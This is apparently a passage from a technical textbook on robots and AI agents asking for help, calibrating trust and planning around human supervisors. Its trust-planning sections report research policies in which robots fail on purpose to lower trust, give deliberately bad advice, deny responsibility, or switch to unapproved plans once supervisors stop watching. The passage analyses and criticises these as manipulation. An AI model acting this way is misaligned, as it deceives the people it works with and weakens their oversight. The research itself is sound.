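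The vehicle needs more confidence to skip the question when a wrong choice would lose more points. If the supervisor is always right and the vehicle's confidence in its choice is p, asking saves 30 × (1 − p) points on average, because it prevents a 30-point loss whenever the vehicle would have chosen wrongly. If asking deducts 3 points, the vehicle should ask whenever its confidence is below 90 per cent. If the bad road were worth −290 points, it should ask below 99 per cent. A user who sees only a confidence score has to work out this threshold without help.

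When nobody can answer, the vehicle can decline the task. If turning back is worth 0, the vehicle should take the north road only when its confidence is above two-thirds. The off-switch game is a version of this problem in which the user can only allow an action or veto it.

### Calibrating a robot's questions

These calculations need reliable probabilities, and language models are often confident when they are wrong. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, introduced a method called KnowNo for robots that plan with a language model. It uses conformal prediction, the kind of statistics behind conformal policy control, to decide when the robot should ask:

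1. The language model proposes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the program adds an option E for anything not listed.
2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, and the program records the probability it gives to each letter.
3. Engineers do the same in advance for a set of past cases in which they know the right answer. They set a threshold that the right option's probability reached in the required share of those cases.
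4. In a new case, the robot keeps every option whose probability reaches the threshold. If exactly one remains, the robot acts on it. Otherwise it asks a person.

Suppose the engineers have 99 past cases and want 85 per cent success. They sort the probabilities the model gave to the right option in each case from highest to lowest, and use the 85th as the threshold. (With N cases and a permitted failure rate of ε, they would use number (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.) Say the threshold is 0.20. A user asks the robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there are two bowls on the counter. If the model gives 0.55 to the plastic bowl and 0.25 to the metal one, both are above the threshold, so the robot asks which bowl the user means. If it gives them 0.85 and 0.10, only the plastic bowl is above the threshold, so the robot takes it without asking.

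For a task with several steps, Ren and colleagues score each past case by the lowest probability the model gave to a correct step. A plan whose correct steps had probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8 scores 0.4. The guarantee then applies to the whole task, so small risks at successive steps cannot add up to more than the total risk the user accepted.

### What the guarantee covers

Ren and colleagues prove that the robot will complete at least the chosen share of new tasks. A misleading sample of past cases could still produce a bad threshold. They used 400 cases and set the threshold cautiously enough to keep the chance of this to 1 per cent.

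The guaranteed 85 per cent success rate is an average over all tasks, including those on which a person helped, so the rate when the robot acts alone can be lower. If the robot asks for help on 80 tasks out of 100 and completes them all, it could fail on 15 of the other 20 without breaking the guarantee.

As with conformal policy control, the guarantee may fail if new tasks do not come from the same distribution as the past cases. The proof also assumes that the person answers correctly, that the text given to the model describes everything relevant, and that the robot can carry out the step it selects. The last assumption failed in a test with a real kitchen robot. The target was 85 per cent, and the robot chose a correct plan in 87 per cent of cases but completed only 76 per cent of the tasks.

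The model's probabilities don't have to be accurate. When Ren and colleagues substituted GPT-3.5, which was biased towards options D and E, the method still met its target for correct plans. But the robot would have needed help in 86 per cent of cases instead of 67 per cent. A worse model therefore takes more of the user's time but doesn't make the plans less reliable.

### Success and help rates

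KnowNo needs a short list of options, which many newer robots don't have because their models turn camera images and an instruction directly into arm movements. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues, 2026) gives these robots a second network, trained to predict how far each proposed movement differs from what an expert would do. The robot asks for help when the predicted difference exceeds a threshold.

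Engineers choose the threshold by running the robot on separate practice tasks with many candidate thresholds and counting the failures. Suppose the user accepts a failure rate of 20 per cent, and engineers try ten thresholds on 100 tasks each. To keep the chance of approving any bad threshold to 10 per cent, they can approve only those with at most 10 failures. They then pick the approved threshold that led to the fewest requests for help. Because they count completed tasks rather than correct plans, the failures include movements that go wrong.

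The table compares the results with those of KnowNo. Liu and colleagues tested three models on four sets of simulated tasks, and the figures for each model are averages over the four sets.

| Test | Target | Success without help | Success with help | How often the robot asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues, kitchen tasks | 85% | 51% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Ren and colleagues, sorting toy food | 75% | 38% | 74% | 58% of steps |
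| Liu and colleagues, MiniVLA | 65%; 35% on long tasks | 52% | 63% | 21% of steps |
| Liu and colleagues, OpenVLA | 75%; 40% on long tasks | 57% | 69% | 33% of steps |
| Liu and colleagues, π₀-FAST | 80%; 40% on long tasks | 63% | 72% | 49% of steps |

Robots clearly succeed more often when they ask for help, but these robots needed a lot of it. The food-sorting robot asked for help in 92 per cent of trials. On long tasks, π₀-FAST handed 66 per cent of its steps to the expert and still failed more often than it succeeded.

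When Liu and colleagues let π₀-FAST choose when to ask an expert for help, its success rate was 72.0 per cent, compared with 65.5 per cent when it asked equally often at random moments and 62.8 per cent with no help. Most of the gain came from choosing when to ask, and the rest came from having an expert do some of the work. The expert was another trained policy, so the results don't show how well a person would cope with a robot that hands over control in the middle of a movement.

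The robot can also learn from the help it receives. Liu and colleagues saved the expert's corrections as examples for the robot to consult, and over successive rounds the robot succeeded more often and asked for help less. They had to reset the threshold with fresh practice tasks after each round, because the new examples changed how the robot behaved.

### Unclear requests and missing skills

If the supervisor tells the escort vehicle to go to the depot and there are two depots, the vehicle can ask which one. The supervisor can't help by explaining the instruction if the only road crosses a ford that the vehicle has never learned to cross.

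*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) describes a robot that generates several possible movements and uses a learned model of the world to predict where each would lead. A vision-language model describes the predicted outcomes and judges which of them fit the instruction, with "none of the above" as an extra option. Conformal prediction then determines which options remain. If one movement remains, the robot carries it out, and if several remain, it asks the user what they meant. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to take over the controls and later trains on what the person did.

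Yuan and colleagues report a 30 per cent improvement in ambiguous situations over earlier methods that took the vision-language model's confidence at face value. Separating the two kinds of request also saves the user effort, since answering a question takes much less work than guiding a robot arm.

### Learning when to act alone

KnowNo uses the same threshold in every situation. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, instead have the agent learn how much supervision each situation needs. Their agent chooses an action together with one of four levels of autonomy:

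- The person performs the action.
- The agent asks for approval before acting.
- The agent acts while a person watches and can take over.
- The agent acts with nobody watching.

The planner minimises the total cost of the task, which includes the supervisor's time. Suppose an approval adds 3 points to that cost, watching adds 1, and taking over adds another 10. Watching then has a lower cost on average than approving if the supervisor takes over less than one time in five. The agent doesn't know that frequency at first and estimates it from the supervisor's approvals, refusals and takeovers.

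The designer lists the levels of autonomy allowed for each action in each situation. *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (2020) specifies that the policy uses only the listed levels. The agent may try a new level only after a person gives permission.

In a simulation by Basich and colleagues, a delivery robot had to cross roads and open doors on a campus. On its first run, it asked for approval for 46 per cent of its actions and took 42 per cent alone. By run 150, it had stopped asking for approval and took 87.5 per cent of its actions alone, leaving the rest to a person. It needed about 275 pieces of feedback to reach that point, most of them early on.

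In this model, an agent's "competence" is the most efficient level of autonomy given how its supervisor responds, which need not match its ability. A supervisor who underestimates the agent will keep vetoing actions it could perform safely, so the agent will learn to keep asking. A supervisor who trusts it too much may let it act alone where it shouldn't. The agent may also miss the reason for a veto. Basich and colleagues give the example of a robot that can open doors by pushing but not by pulling, and can't tell which kind of door it faces. Sensible feedback then looks random to the robot, and it may settle for a low level of autonomy at every door.

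### Reassessing when something unexpected happens

A decision to act alone can become wrong during the mission. In *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2023), the agent therefore checks its predictions as it goes. Before setting off, a simulated delivery vehicle estimates its chance of reaching each of three destinations and picks the best. On the way, it compares what it observes with what it predicted, using a "surprise index", the total probability of all outcomes less likely than the one it observed.

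Suppose the vehicle predicted a probability of 0.70 of seeing no craters, 0.20 of seeing one, 0.07 of seeing two and 0.03 of seeing three. If it sees one crater, the index is 0.07 + 0.03 = 0.10. If it sees two, the index is 0.03, which is below the trigger of 0.05, so the vehicle simulates the rest of the journey again with what it now knows and changes its destination if another looks better.

Conlon and colleagues ran 100 deliveries with each of several methods. Having the vehicle reassess its chances made no difference when the obstacles stayed where the map showed them. When the obstacles moved soon after the start, the vehicle that reassessed made significantly more deliveries than one that had estimated its chances only once.

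The same algorithm can also provide a supplemental assurance. In *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2024), a real robot reported its updated confidence to a supervisor but could not change its own route. When a box blocked the way, the robot stopped and reported "very bad confidence". The supervisor drove it round the box and handed back control. The demonstration worked in all the trials described in the paper, but the supervisor was Conlon, who knew exactly what the reports meant.

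In simulation, comparing an observation with the prediction took about 0.003 seconds, but each full reassessment took 46 seconds on average because the program had to simulate the journey several times. A more sensitive trigger made the confidence reports more accurate but increased the time spent on reassessment. A delivery robot can probably halt for 46 seconds without trouble, but the escort vehicle's pursuer could catch up in that time, so the planner should penalize the halt.

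### Language models that decline to answer

A language model can decline a question by saying it doesn't know. If training gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, it rewards guessing over declining. A guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right scores 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" scores 0.

Developers can train a model to decline when it is unsure by penalising wrong answers. If a right answer scores 1, declining scores 0 and a wrong answer loses k, then answering with confidence p scores p − k(1 − p) on average. The model does better to decline whenever p is below k / (1 + k). With k = 1 it should answer only if it is more than 50 per cent confident, and with k = 9 only if it is more than 90 per cent confident. The penalty works only if the model can tell its better guesses from its worse ones. If it can't, a heavy penalty teaches it to decline nearly everything.

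AA-Omniscience, a factual knowledge test by the company Artificial Analysis, scores models this way. According to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, the main score rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and has no penalty for declining. It runs from −100 to 100, and a model that gives equal numbers of right and wrong answers scores 0. A separate "hallucination rate" measures how often a model guessed instead of declining, counting only the questions it did not answer correctly.

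Even a very accurate model can guess often. In one set of results from Artificial Analysis, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 67 per cent, and a main score of 43. If the score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Fable 5.1 answered about 24 per cent of the questions wrongly and declined 9 per cent, so it guessed on nearly three-quarters of the questions it did not answer correctly. The three lowest guessing rates in the same results were 1, 12 and 13 per cent.

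A low rate doesn't make a model useful, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. The model with the rate of 1 per cent, MiniCPM5-1B, was very small. Fable 5.1 came within a point of the top score because it knew a great deal, even though it usually guessed when it didn't know. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that only four of the first 40 models tested scored above zero, and the winner's 13 points also came mainly from its accuracy.

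When a model declines questions, it misses some that it would have guessed correctly. Fable 5.1 can't have lost more than 9 percentage points of accuracy this way, and probably lost much less. A more cautious model loses more. Suppose a model is 90 per cent confident on 60 questions and 30 per cent confident on another 40, and these confidence levels are accurate. If it answers everything, it gets 66 right and 34 wrong. If it declines the 40 it is less sure of, it gets 54 right and 6 wrong. Giving up 12 right answers to avoid 28 wrong ones is worthwhile for medical advice, but perhaps not for a quiz.

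### The cost of asking too often

An agent that asks about everything leaves the user with most of the work they wanted to delegate. Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (*CoFineLLM*, 2025) measured how quickly requests for help increase as the user demands more reliability. They trained a small language model to plan missions in a grid world, such as fetching a key and putting it next to a ball. Training penalized the model whenever a wrong action passed the conformal threshold along with the right one, because the planner would then have to ask for help.

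Trained this way with a success target of 95 per cent, the planner asked for help on 9.7 per cent of steps, compared with 12.7 per cent after ordinary training. It planned 50 per cent of missions without asking any questions, up from 41 per cent, and its success rate stayed at 98.7 per cent. The next table shows the same planner at four success targets.

| Target | Missions planned correctly | Steps on which it asked | Missions planned without a question |
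|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 97.0% | 1.0% | 92.2% |
| 90% | 97.6% | 4.4% | 70.3% |
| 95% | 98.7% | 9.7% | 49.8% |
| 96% | 99.0% | 13.3% | 38.3% |

Raising the target from 85 to 96 per cent led to 13 times as many questions and only two more correct missions in every hundred. The planner beat its target every time, so a designer who wanted 97 per cent success could have set the target at 85 and interrupted the user on very few missions. Designers should measure the actual success rate before asking for a stricter guarantee. The two extra correct missions might still be worth the added questions if each failure meant a captured passenger.

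Waiting for an answer can also be dangerous. In another simulation by Basich and colleagues, a driverless car had to pass an obstacle by moving into the oncoming lane. It could ask for approval before pulling out, but once in the lane it could no longer safely stop to wait for a reply. From then on it relied on a person to watch and take over if necessary. An escort vehicle should likewise ask about a narrow valley before it drives in.

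The guarantees assume that the person keeps answering correctly however many questions the robot asks. A tired supervisor may just approve whatever the vehicle suggests. At the fork, a question was worth up to 6 points when the supervisor was wrong one time in ten, and nothing when they were wrong three times in ten. If frequent questions raise the error rate that much, asking unimportant questions makes the important ones worthless. A planner that applies a fixed penalty per question will miss this effect. A designer could instead increase the penalty when the vehicle has recently asked several other questions, so that it saves the supervisor's attention for the junctions where a mistake would be worst.

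## Planning with an estimate of the user's trust

A supervisor may take over without being asked, for example if the escort vehicle heads for a narrow valley and they doubt that it can get through. A planner that can predict this can choose another road, or first do something to change the supervisor's mind. It needs an estimate of how much the supervisor trusts the vehicle, and a model of how the vehicle's actions raise or lower that trust.

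### Trust as a hidden state

Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, built such a planner for a robot arm that helps a person clear a table. On the table are three sealed water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. The robot reaches for one object at a time, and the person either lets it carry on or picks up the object themselves. The team's reward depends on the object and the outcome:

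| Outcome | Bottle | Can | Glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot moves it safely | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot drops it | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person takes over | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The glass earns the most, but it is also the object that a wary person is most likely to take away. The robot cannot observe trust, so Chen and colleagues made it the hidden part of the state in a POMDP, as the pursuer's position is for the escort vehicle. They call the model a trust-POMDP. It works in a cycle:

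1. The robot keeps a probability for each of seven levels of trust.
2. For each object, it predicts how likely the person is to intervene at each level.
3. It reaches for the object that begins the best plan for the whole table, even if another object would earn more immediately.
4. It observes whether the person intervened and, if not, whether it succeeded. It then updates the probabilities.

The fourth step relies on a formula for how trust changes:

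θ′ ~ N(αθ + β, σ),

where θ is trust before the outcome, θ′ is trust after it, and N is a bell curve with mean αθ + β and standard deviation σ. Each kind of outcome, such as a success with the can, has its own α, β and σ. Suppose α is 0.8 and β is 1.4 for a success. Trust then rises on average from 3 to 3.8, but only from 6 to 6.2. If α is 0.6 and β is 0.4 for a failure, trust falls from 3 to 2.2 and from 6 to 4. These constants are invented, but they follow the pattern in the data, where people with high trust gained less from a success and lost more from a failure.

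Two more formulas predict whether the person will intervene:

b = S(gθ + h),

P(person lets the robot carry on) = S(b r₊ + (1 − b) r₋).

Here b is the person's confidence that the robot will succeed, r₊ and r₋ are the rewards for success and failure, and g and h are constants fitted for each object. The function S(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. A person who gives the robot a 50 per cent chance of success with the glass will let it carry on only 5 per cent of the time. This rises to 50 per cent of the time at 75 per cent confidence, and to 86 per cent at 90 per cent confidence. For a bottle, it rises only from 62 to 71 per cent as confidence goes from 50 to 90 per cent. The formula is crude, since it implies that someone certain of success would still take a bottle away about a quarter of the time.

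Chen and colleagues fitted the constants to data from 222 people, who watched videos of the robot online, chose whether to intervene and rated their trust after each object. The model fitted their choices only slightly better than one in which confidence in the robot never changed, and it had more constants to fit.

### Starting with the bottles

In the main experiments the robot never dropped anything, so every intervention was unnecessary. A planner that did not account for trust had the robot reach for the glass first, then the can, then the bottles. The trust-POMDP planner had it start with the bottles and leave the glass until last. Chen and colleagues compared the two planners with 201 people online and 20 who worked with a real robot.

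In the online experiment, people intervened 54 per cent less often on the can and 31 per cent less often on the glass when the robot used the trust-POMDP. With the real robot, people never intervened on the can and intervened 71 per cent less often on the glass. The team's total reward was significantly higher in both experiments.

Average self-reported trust did not differ clearly between the two planners, although people behaved differently. Chen and colleagues suggest that early successes count for more than later ones. People who let the other robot move the glass at the start quickly gained a lot of trust, which may have offset the effect of the interventions.

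These results are good evidence that the order of tasks matters. They are weaker evidence that estimating trust during the task helps, because the robot wasn't compared with one that always started with the safest object. An escort vehicle with such a rule would drive some easy roads for a new supervisor before it tried the valley. An estimate should help more when supervisors differ in how much they trust the vehicle, since one who already trusts it doesn't need the demonstration.

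### Failing on purpose

A robot that is bad at handling glasses needs the person to intervene. Chen and colleagues simulated a robot that drops the glass 90 per cent of the time and can also choose to fail with any object. They reduced the reward for moving a bottle to 0.3.

The planner's best policy starts with the can to test the person's trust. If the person takes the can, their trust is probably already low, and the robot does not need to reduce it. If the person lets the robot carry on, the robot deliberately fails with the bottles to reduce their trust, so that they are likely to step in when it reaches for the glass.

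Failing with the three bottles can increase the total reward by making the person more likely to take the glass. If the person lets the robot try the glass, the average reward is 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8, compared with 0 if they take it themselves. Failing with the bottles gives up at most 0.9, so it is worthwhile if it makes the person about 12 percentage points more likely to take the glass. With the original reward of 1 for each bottle, the increase would have to be 38 points.

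Over 10,000 simulated runs, this policy scored −1.36 on average, while a policy that maximised trust scored −1.65. The trust-maximising policy reached for the glass first, when trust was lowest, because the person would then probably take it and never see the robot fail. More trust can therefore mean worse results, but the difference was small, and nobody tested the deliberate failures on people. The simulated person followed the fitted formulas, which rest on the assumption that people do not expect the robot to deceive them. Someone who realised that the robot was dropping bottles on purpose might react quite differently.

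### What the planner assumes about distrust

Other models of trust lead to other policies. *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) calculates expected trust as p/(p + n), where p is the person's accumulated good experience of the robot and n is their accumulated bad experience. A success adds 10 to p and a failure adds 20 to n. If p is 100 and n is 50, trust is 0.67. A success raises it to 0.69, and a failure lowers it to 0.59. With much more experience, when p is 300 and n is 150, trust is still 0.67, but a failure lowers it only to 0.64.

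Guo and colleagues simulated a person and a robot searching 15 sites for threats. The robot scans each site and recommends whether the person should put on heavy protective gear, which slows them down. A person who distrusts the robot might ignore its advice and rely on their own information, which the researchers call disuse, or do the opposite of what it recommends, which is reverse psychology.

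If the planner assumes reverse psychology, meaning that a distrustful person does the opposite of what it recommends, its best policy is to recommend the opposite of the action that person should take. Someone who always does the opposite is as easy to steer as someone who always obeys. When trust is near the midpoint, the planner gives bad advice to lower trust, because failures change trust faster than successes do.

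Guo and colleagues tried to correct this by adding a bonus for advice that raises trust. The bonus is about 30 points at the first site and falls to almost nothing by the last. The table gives average scores when the robot's sensors are accurate and trust starts at 0.33. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Planner's assumption and reward | Score if distrustful people do the opposite | Score if they ignore advice | Final trust |
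|---|---|---|---|
| They do the opposite; mission reward only | −768 | −809 | 0.22 |
| They do the opposite; trust bonus added | −833 | −763 | 0.35 |
| They ignore advice; mission reward only | −878 | −711 | 0.48 |

The manipulative policy does best only if people do the opposite of what they are advised, and worst if they ignore the advice. The bonus barely restores trust, and it reduces the score by 65 points if the planner's assumption is right. When trust started at 0.67, the same bonus reduced the score by only 3 points. All the people were simulated, and a designer would need good evidence about how real users respond to distrust before building either assumption into a planner.

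A trust model can also include what the robot says. In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025) ran an online experiment in which people either let a robot deliver medicine on its own or steered it themselves. The robot succeeded on three-quarters of the deliveries it made on its own, and after each failure it gave one of four kinds of message. They fitted a model with two hidden states, high and low trust, to the choices of 16 people over 60 trials each.

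| Event | Chance that high trust stays high | Chance that low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 100% | 21% |
| Failure, then denial of responsibility | 88% | 0% |
| Failure, then short explanation | 83% | 0% |
| Failure, then long explanation | 74% | 10% |
| Failure, then apology and promise | 67% | 4% |

With so few people, the smaller differences may be due to chance. But a planner that used these figures to keep trust high would deny responsibility whenever trust was already high, whether or not the denial was true. Mangalindan and colleagues reject denial when the robot is at fault, but the trust model does not rule it out, so the designer would have to prohibit it separately.

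### Earning trust and then using it

Explicable plans, which match what the supervisor expects, are often less efficient than the agent's own best plan. In *Trust-Aware Planning* (Zahedi, Verma and colleagues, 2021), the agent follows explicable plans only until it has earned enough trust to switch to its own best plan.

The planner represents trust as one of four levels, and the supervisor watches less as trust rises. In a demonstration with a simulated rover, the chance of being watched falls from 100 per cent at the lowest level to 24 per cent at the highest. Trust goes up a level if the supervisor sees a perfectly explicable plan, and may go down if they see a surprising one. It also goes up if the task succeeds while they aren't watching, whatever the plan was. With most of the settings the researchers tried, the best policy was to follow the expected plan at the two lower levels and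 the most efficient plan at the two higher ones.

The study recruited 79 people to supervise a simulated robot for ten rounds. In each round, they could watch the robot and stop it, or earn extra points by labelling images. The analysis excluded anyone who had watched in three rounds or fewer. By the last round, average trust on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.74 with the trust-aware policy, 0.55 with a random mixture of plans and 0.39 when the robot always took the lowest-cost plan. Trust grew fastest when the robot always did what people expected, but this made the combined cost of its plans and people's watching much higher.

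Under this policy, the escort vehicle would take the bridge, as the supervisor expects, on its first few missions, then switch to the faster ford once the supervisor had mostly stopped watching. If the vehicle is wrong about the depth of the water, nobody may be there to stop it. Zahedi and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They assume that the robot's model of the task is correct, and suggest that where it may not be, a large penalty for failing unobserved could keep the robot from building complete trust.

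The same problem affects the trust-POMDP. If the robot's model rated it as good at handling glasses when it usually dropped them, the robot would start with the bottles to build trust, and then break the glass once the user trusted it.

### Keeping other drivers guessing

Being predictable can also make an agent less able to influence people. In *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Mun and colleagues, 2022), 45 people online and 10 in a driving simulator shared the road with an autonomous car that tried to make them slow down. Over 36 encounters, people learned what the car would do and gave way to it less.

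To prevent this, the researchers added to the robot's reward λ times the person's uncertainty about whether the robot was really trying to avoid a collision. They tested this method on a drone that crossed the paths of 11 people, 25 times with each version. The new version varied how close a person had to come before it gave way, and it spent significantly less time backing away than a drone that always gave way at the same distance.

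*Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026) aims to keep some of this leverage without losing people's trust. In the paper, a car repeatedly merges into a lane in front of a human driver who is not its user and has delegated nothing to it. Trust here means the driver's belief that the car will behave safely.

The planner estimates φ (phi), which runs from 0 if the driver sees the car as assertive to 1 if they expect it to give way. It also calculates H, the driver's uncertainty, which is highest when φ is 0.5. When the two cars are close enough to compete for the lane, it adds this cost to each possible manoeuvre:

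cost = β C_influence + (1 − β) C_trust,

C_influence = 0.8(1 − H)² + 0.2φ²,

C_trust = 0.9H² + 0.1(1 − φ)².

With β = 1, the planner keeps the driver unsure, because the influence cost rises from 0.05 at φ = 0.5 to 0.39 at φ = 0.9 (with H scaled to run from 0 to 1). With β = 0, it makes the car's behaviour clear, because the trust cost falls from 0.93 to 0.20 between the same two points. The planner gives a prohibitive penalty to any manoeuvre whose estimated task cost, with a margin for risk, exceeds a fixed limit, so safety and the merge itself are not part of this tradeoff.

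An adaptive version switches β between 0 and 1 from one merge to the next. It becomes unpredictable if fewer than 60 per cent of the last five merges succeeded or if φ rises above 0.7, and becomes transparent again when neither condition holds.

Thirty people drove against all three versions in a simulator, with 20 merges for each. The table gives their median ratings out of 7.

| Version | Trust | Comfort | Tension or unease |
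|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent (β = 0) | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Adaptive | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Influence-seeking (β = 1) | 2 | 2 | 5 |

As drivers learned that the transparent car would give way, they held their lane and made more progress at its expense. The adaptive car limited their progress about as well as the influence-seeking car did, and people trusted it significantly more. But its median rating of 3 is still below the middle of the scale, so most of the trust that the transparent car earned was lost. Mun and colleagues also ran the adaptive version on a real vehicle, which merged successfully in front of a human driver over repeated runs, but they report no trust ratings from that test.

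A car that is predictable and assertive might avoid the tradeoff, because drivers would know it was going to merge. Simulated drivers yielded no more to such a car than to the transparent one. However, Mun and colleagues had programmed these drivers to become cautious when unsure and aggressive after a period of certainty, so this result largely follows from the program. The 30 people did not encounter a car of this kind.

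### Trust as a state, a reward or a constraint

In the trust-POMDP, trust is only part of the state. The planner tracks trust because it predicts interventions, and will raise or lower it if that helps the team's score. This is better for calibrating trust than maximising it would be, since over-trust doesn't help the team when the robot is likely to drop glasses. But the planner gives trust no value of its own, so if the task ends after the next action, that action's effect on the person's trust doesn't influence the plan.

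Adding a trust term to the reward gives trust a value, as Guo's bonus and BAIT's trust cost do. This has the usual drawbacks of a weighted sum and one more. *ToP-ToM* (Yu, Serhan and Cangelosi, 2023) simulated a version of the card game Cheat, in which an opponent puts cards face down and may lie about them. The robot knows whether the opponent is lying and advises its human partner whether to challenge. The partner doesn't know that the robot has this information. A partner with low trust tends to do the opposite of what the robot advises.

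The researchers trained the robot with three rewards and counted how often it successfully used reverse psychology, giving its partner bad advice so that the partner would do the opposite. If the opponent is lying, the partner challenges, which turns the cards over and exposes the bad advice. If the opponent is honest, the partner lets the move pass and never finds out that the advice was bad.

| Reward | Right decisions when trust was low | Tricks the cards exposed | Tricks that stayed hidden |
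|---|---|---|---|
| Team result only | 73% | 3,484 | 454 |
| Trust always added | 54% | 1,338 | 1,547 |
| Trust added only when it was low | 42% | 192 | 1,468 |

Adding trust to the reward reduced the total number of tricks, but the partner could not detect most of those that remained. Yu and colleagues consider this a good balance between trust and performance, but rewarding an agent for being trusted also rewards it for not being caught. When trust was low, the third policy also led to the right decision less often than random advice, which did so 53 per cent of the time.

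A constraint states how much trust the agent must keep. In *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications*, Yu, Dong and colleagues (2023) wrote constraints for a car on autopilot. The car had to visit three junctions in order without the driver's trust ever falling below 2 out of 7. On arrival, there had to be at least an even chance that trust was 6 or 7. The planner looked for the route most likely to meet these constraints. The route affected trust because it determined which incidents the driver would see the car handle.

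In a simulator study with 21 drivers, the planned routes met the requirements 85 per cent of the time, compared with 77.5 per cent for the shortest routes. Average trust was 4.60 for the planned routes and 4.39 for the shortest. The 7.5-point difference in meeting the requirements amounts to about three drives, and the researchers report no significance test for either difference.

A supervisor can read and dispute such a constraint, but this one requires high trust regardless of how well the car drives. A calibrated version would base the limits on the vehicle's ability. For example, if the escort vehicle gets through 80 per cent of valleys, its planner might have to keep the supervisor's estimated confidence between 70 and 90 per cent. But this would still restrict only the level of trust, not how the vehicle changes it, so if confidence were too high, the vehicle could satisfy the constraint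 by stalling on purpose.

### The charge of manipulation

A robot that drops bottles so that someone will take the glass is manipulating that person in an ordinary sense of the word. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) proposes examining whether a system has an incentive to change people's behaviour, intends to change it, does so covertly, and causes harm.

The trust-POMDP clearly has the incentive, because its reward depends on what the person does. It also fits well with a definition of intent that Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) cite in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, under which a system has intent if it can be understood as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective. The planner simulates the person's falling trust and then picks the deliberate failures, although Chen and colleagues stress that nobody programmed these by hand. *Manipulation and the AI Act*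 (2025) adds that intent can be attributed from the designers' aims or from effects they could have foreseen.

The failures are also covert, because the person at the table takes each dropped bottle for a sincere attempt. Losey and Sadigh (2019), in *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, point out that people usually assume a robot is doing its best to achieve its objective, and learn about the robot on that basis. A robot that accounts for this assumption can exploit it.

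One reply is that influence is unavoidable. A robot that ignores trust still affects it, and the one that started with the glass alarmed people needlessly. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) therefore argues that designers should regulate influence deliberately. It warns that cars which keep cutting in may make human drivers more aggressive. This is a good defence of planning with trust, but it doesn't justify every plan. Starting with the bottles shows people what the robot can do, whereas dropping them on purpose gives a false impression of its ability.

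Chen and colleagues can answer that the false evidence leads to a true belief, because the robot really is bad with glasses and the person's trust ends up closer to its ability. This reply has some force, and it distinguishes their case from the reverse-psychology planner, which lowers people's trust in a robot whose advice could have been accurate. But their model represents trust as a single number, a limitation they acknowledge. The person becomes rightly cautious about the glass by wrongly believing that the robot cannot lift a bottle, so they may do all the work themselves the next time they clear a table.

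It also matters whose reward the planner maximises. At the table, the person shares the robot's score, so they are better off if the glass doesn't break. The driver in the merging study wants to keep going, so the car benefits by making that driver worse off. An unpredictable car might be justified if drivers would otherwise never let it in, but only on grounds of fairness between road users, since the driver who yields does not benefit.

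A useful test of these policies is whether they would still work if the robot disclosed them. If the robot announced that it would start with the bottles to show what it could do, the demonstration would work just as well. If it announced that it was going to drop them on purpose, the failures would not be evidence of its ability, and the policy would probably stop working. BAIT might stay unpredictable even if disclosed, since a driver who knows that the car varies its behaviour still can't tell what it will do next. A policy can pass this test and still be unacceptable. Franklin and colleagues note that guilt trips are manipulative even though they are not hidden, so covertness is only a rough guide to whether a policy is manipulative.

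Speech would be a simpler solution for the glass. Chen and colleagues' robot failed on purpose partly because the arm could not speak. A robot that could say "I usually drop wine glasses" would give the person a reason to step in without wasting bottles or misleading anyone about them. A designer could then remove deliberate failure from the available actions. Chen and colleagues do not report how their planner would have scored without that option, so we don't know how much the ban would reduce assurance.

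## Training language models on written principles

A designer can stop a robot arm from dropping bottles on purpose by deleting that action from the list its planner chooses from. A language-model agent has no such list, because it can write any text or tool call without a separate planner comparing the options first. Its policy is the probability it gives each possible response, which depends on billions of numbers, called parameters, that are adjusted in training. CaMeL leaves the parameters alone and checks tool calls from outside the model. Developers can also change the parameters to make the model less likely to attempt a harmful action.

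### From comparisons to a policy

A new language model has learned only to predict the next word in a vast collection of text, so it may continue a blackmail letter as readily as a polite reply. Preference learning makes some continuations more likely than others:

1. People compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one.
2. A second network, the reward model, learns to score responses so that the scores predict people's choices.
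3. An algorithm adjusts the language model so that it writes responses with high scores.

In the second step, the usual assumption is that

P(people prefer y₁ to y₂) = S(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the responses, r is the score and S is the same function as in the trust-POMDP. A response that scores 1 point more than its rival should win 73 per cent of comparisons, and one that scores 2 points more should win 88 per cent.

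The third step maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π, π₀),

where π₀ is the model before this stage, π is the model after it, and KL measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. This is a weighted sum. The second term keeps the model from drifting into strange text that happens to exploit errors in the reward model. The best policy multiplies each response's original probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

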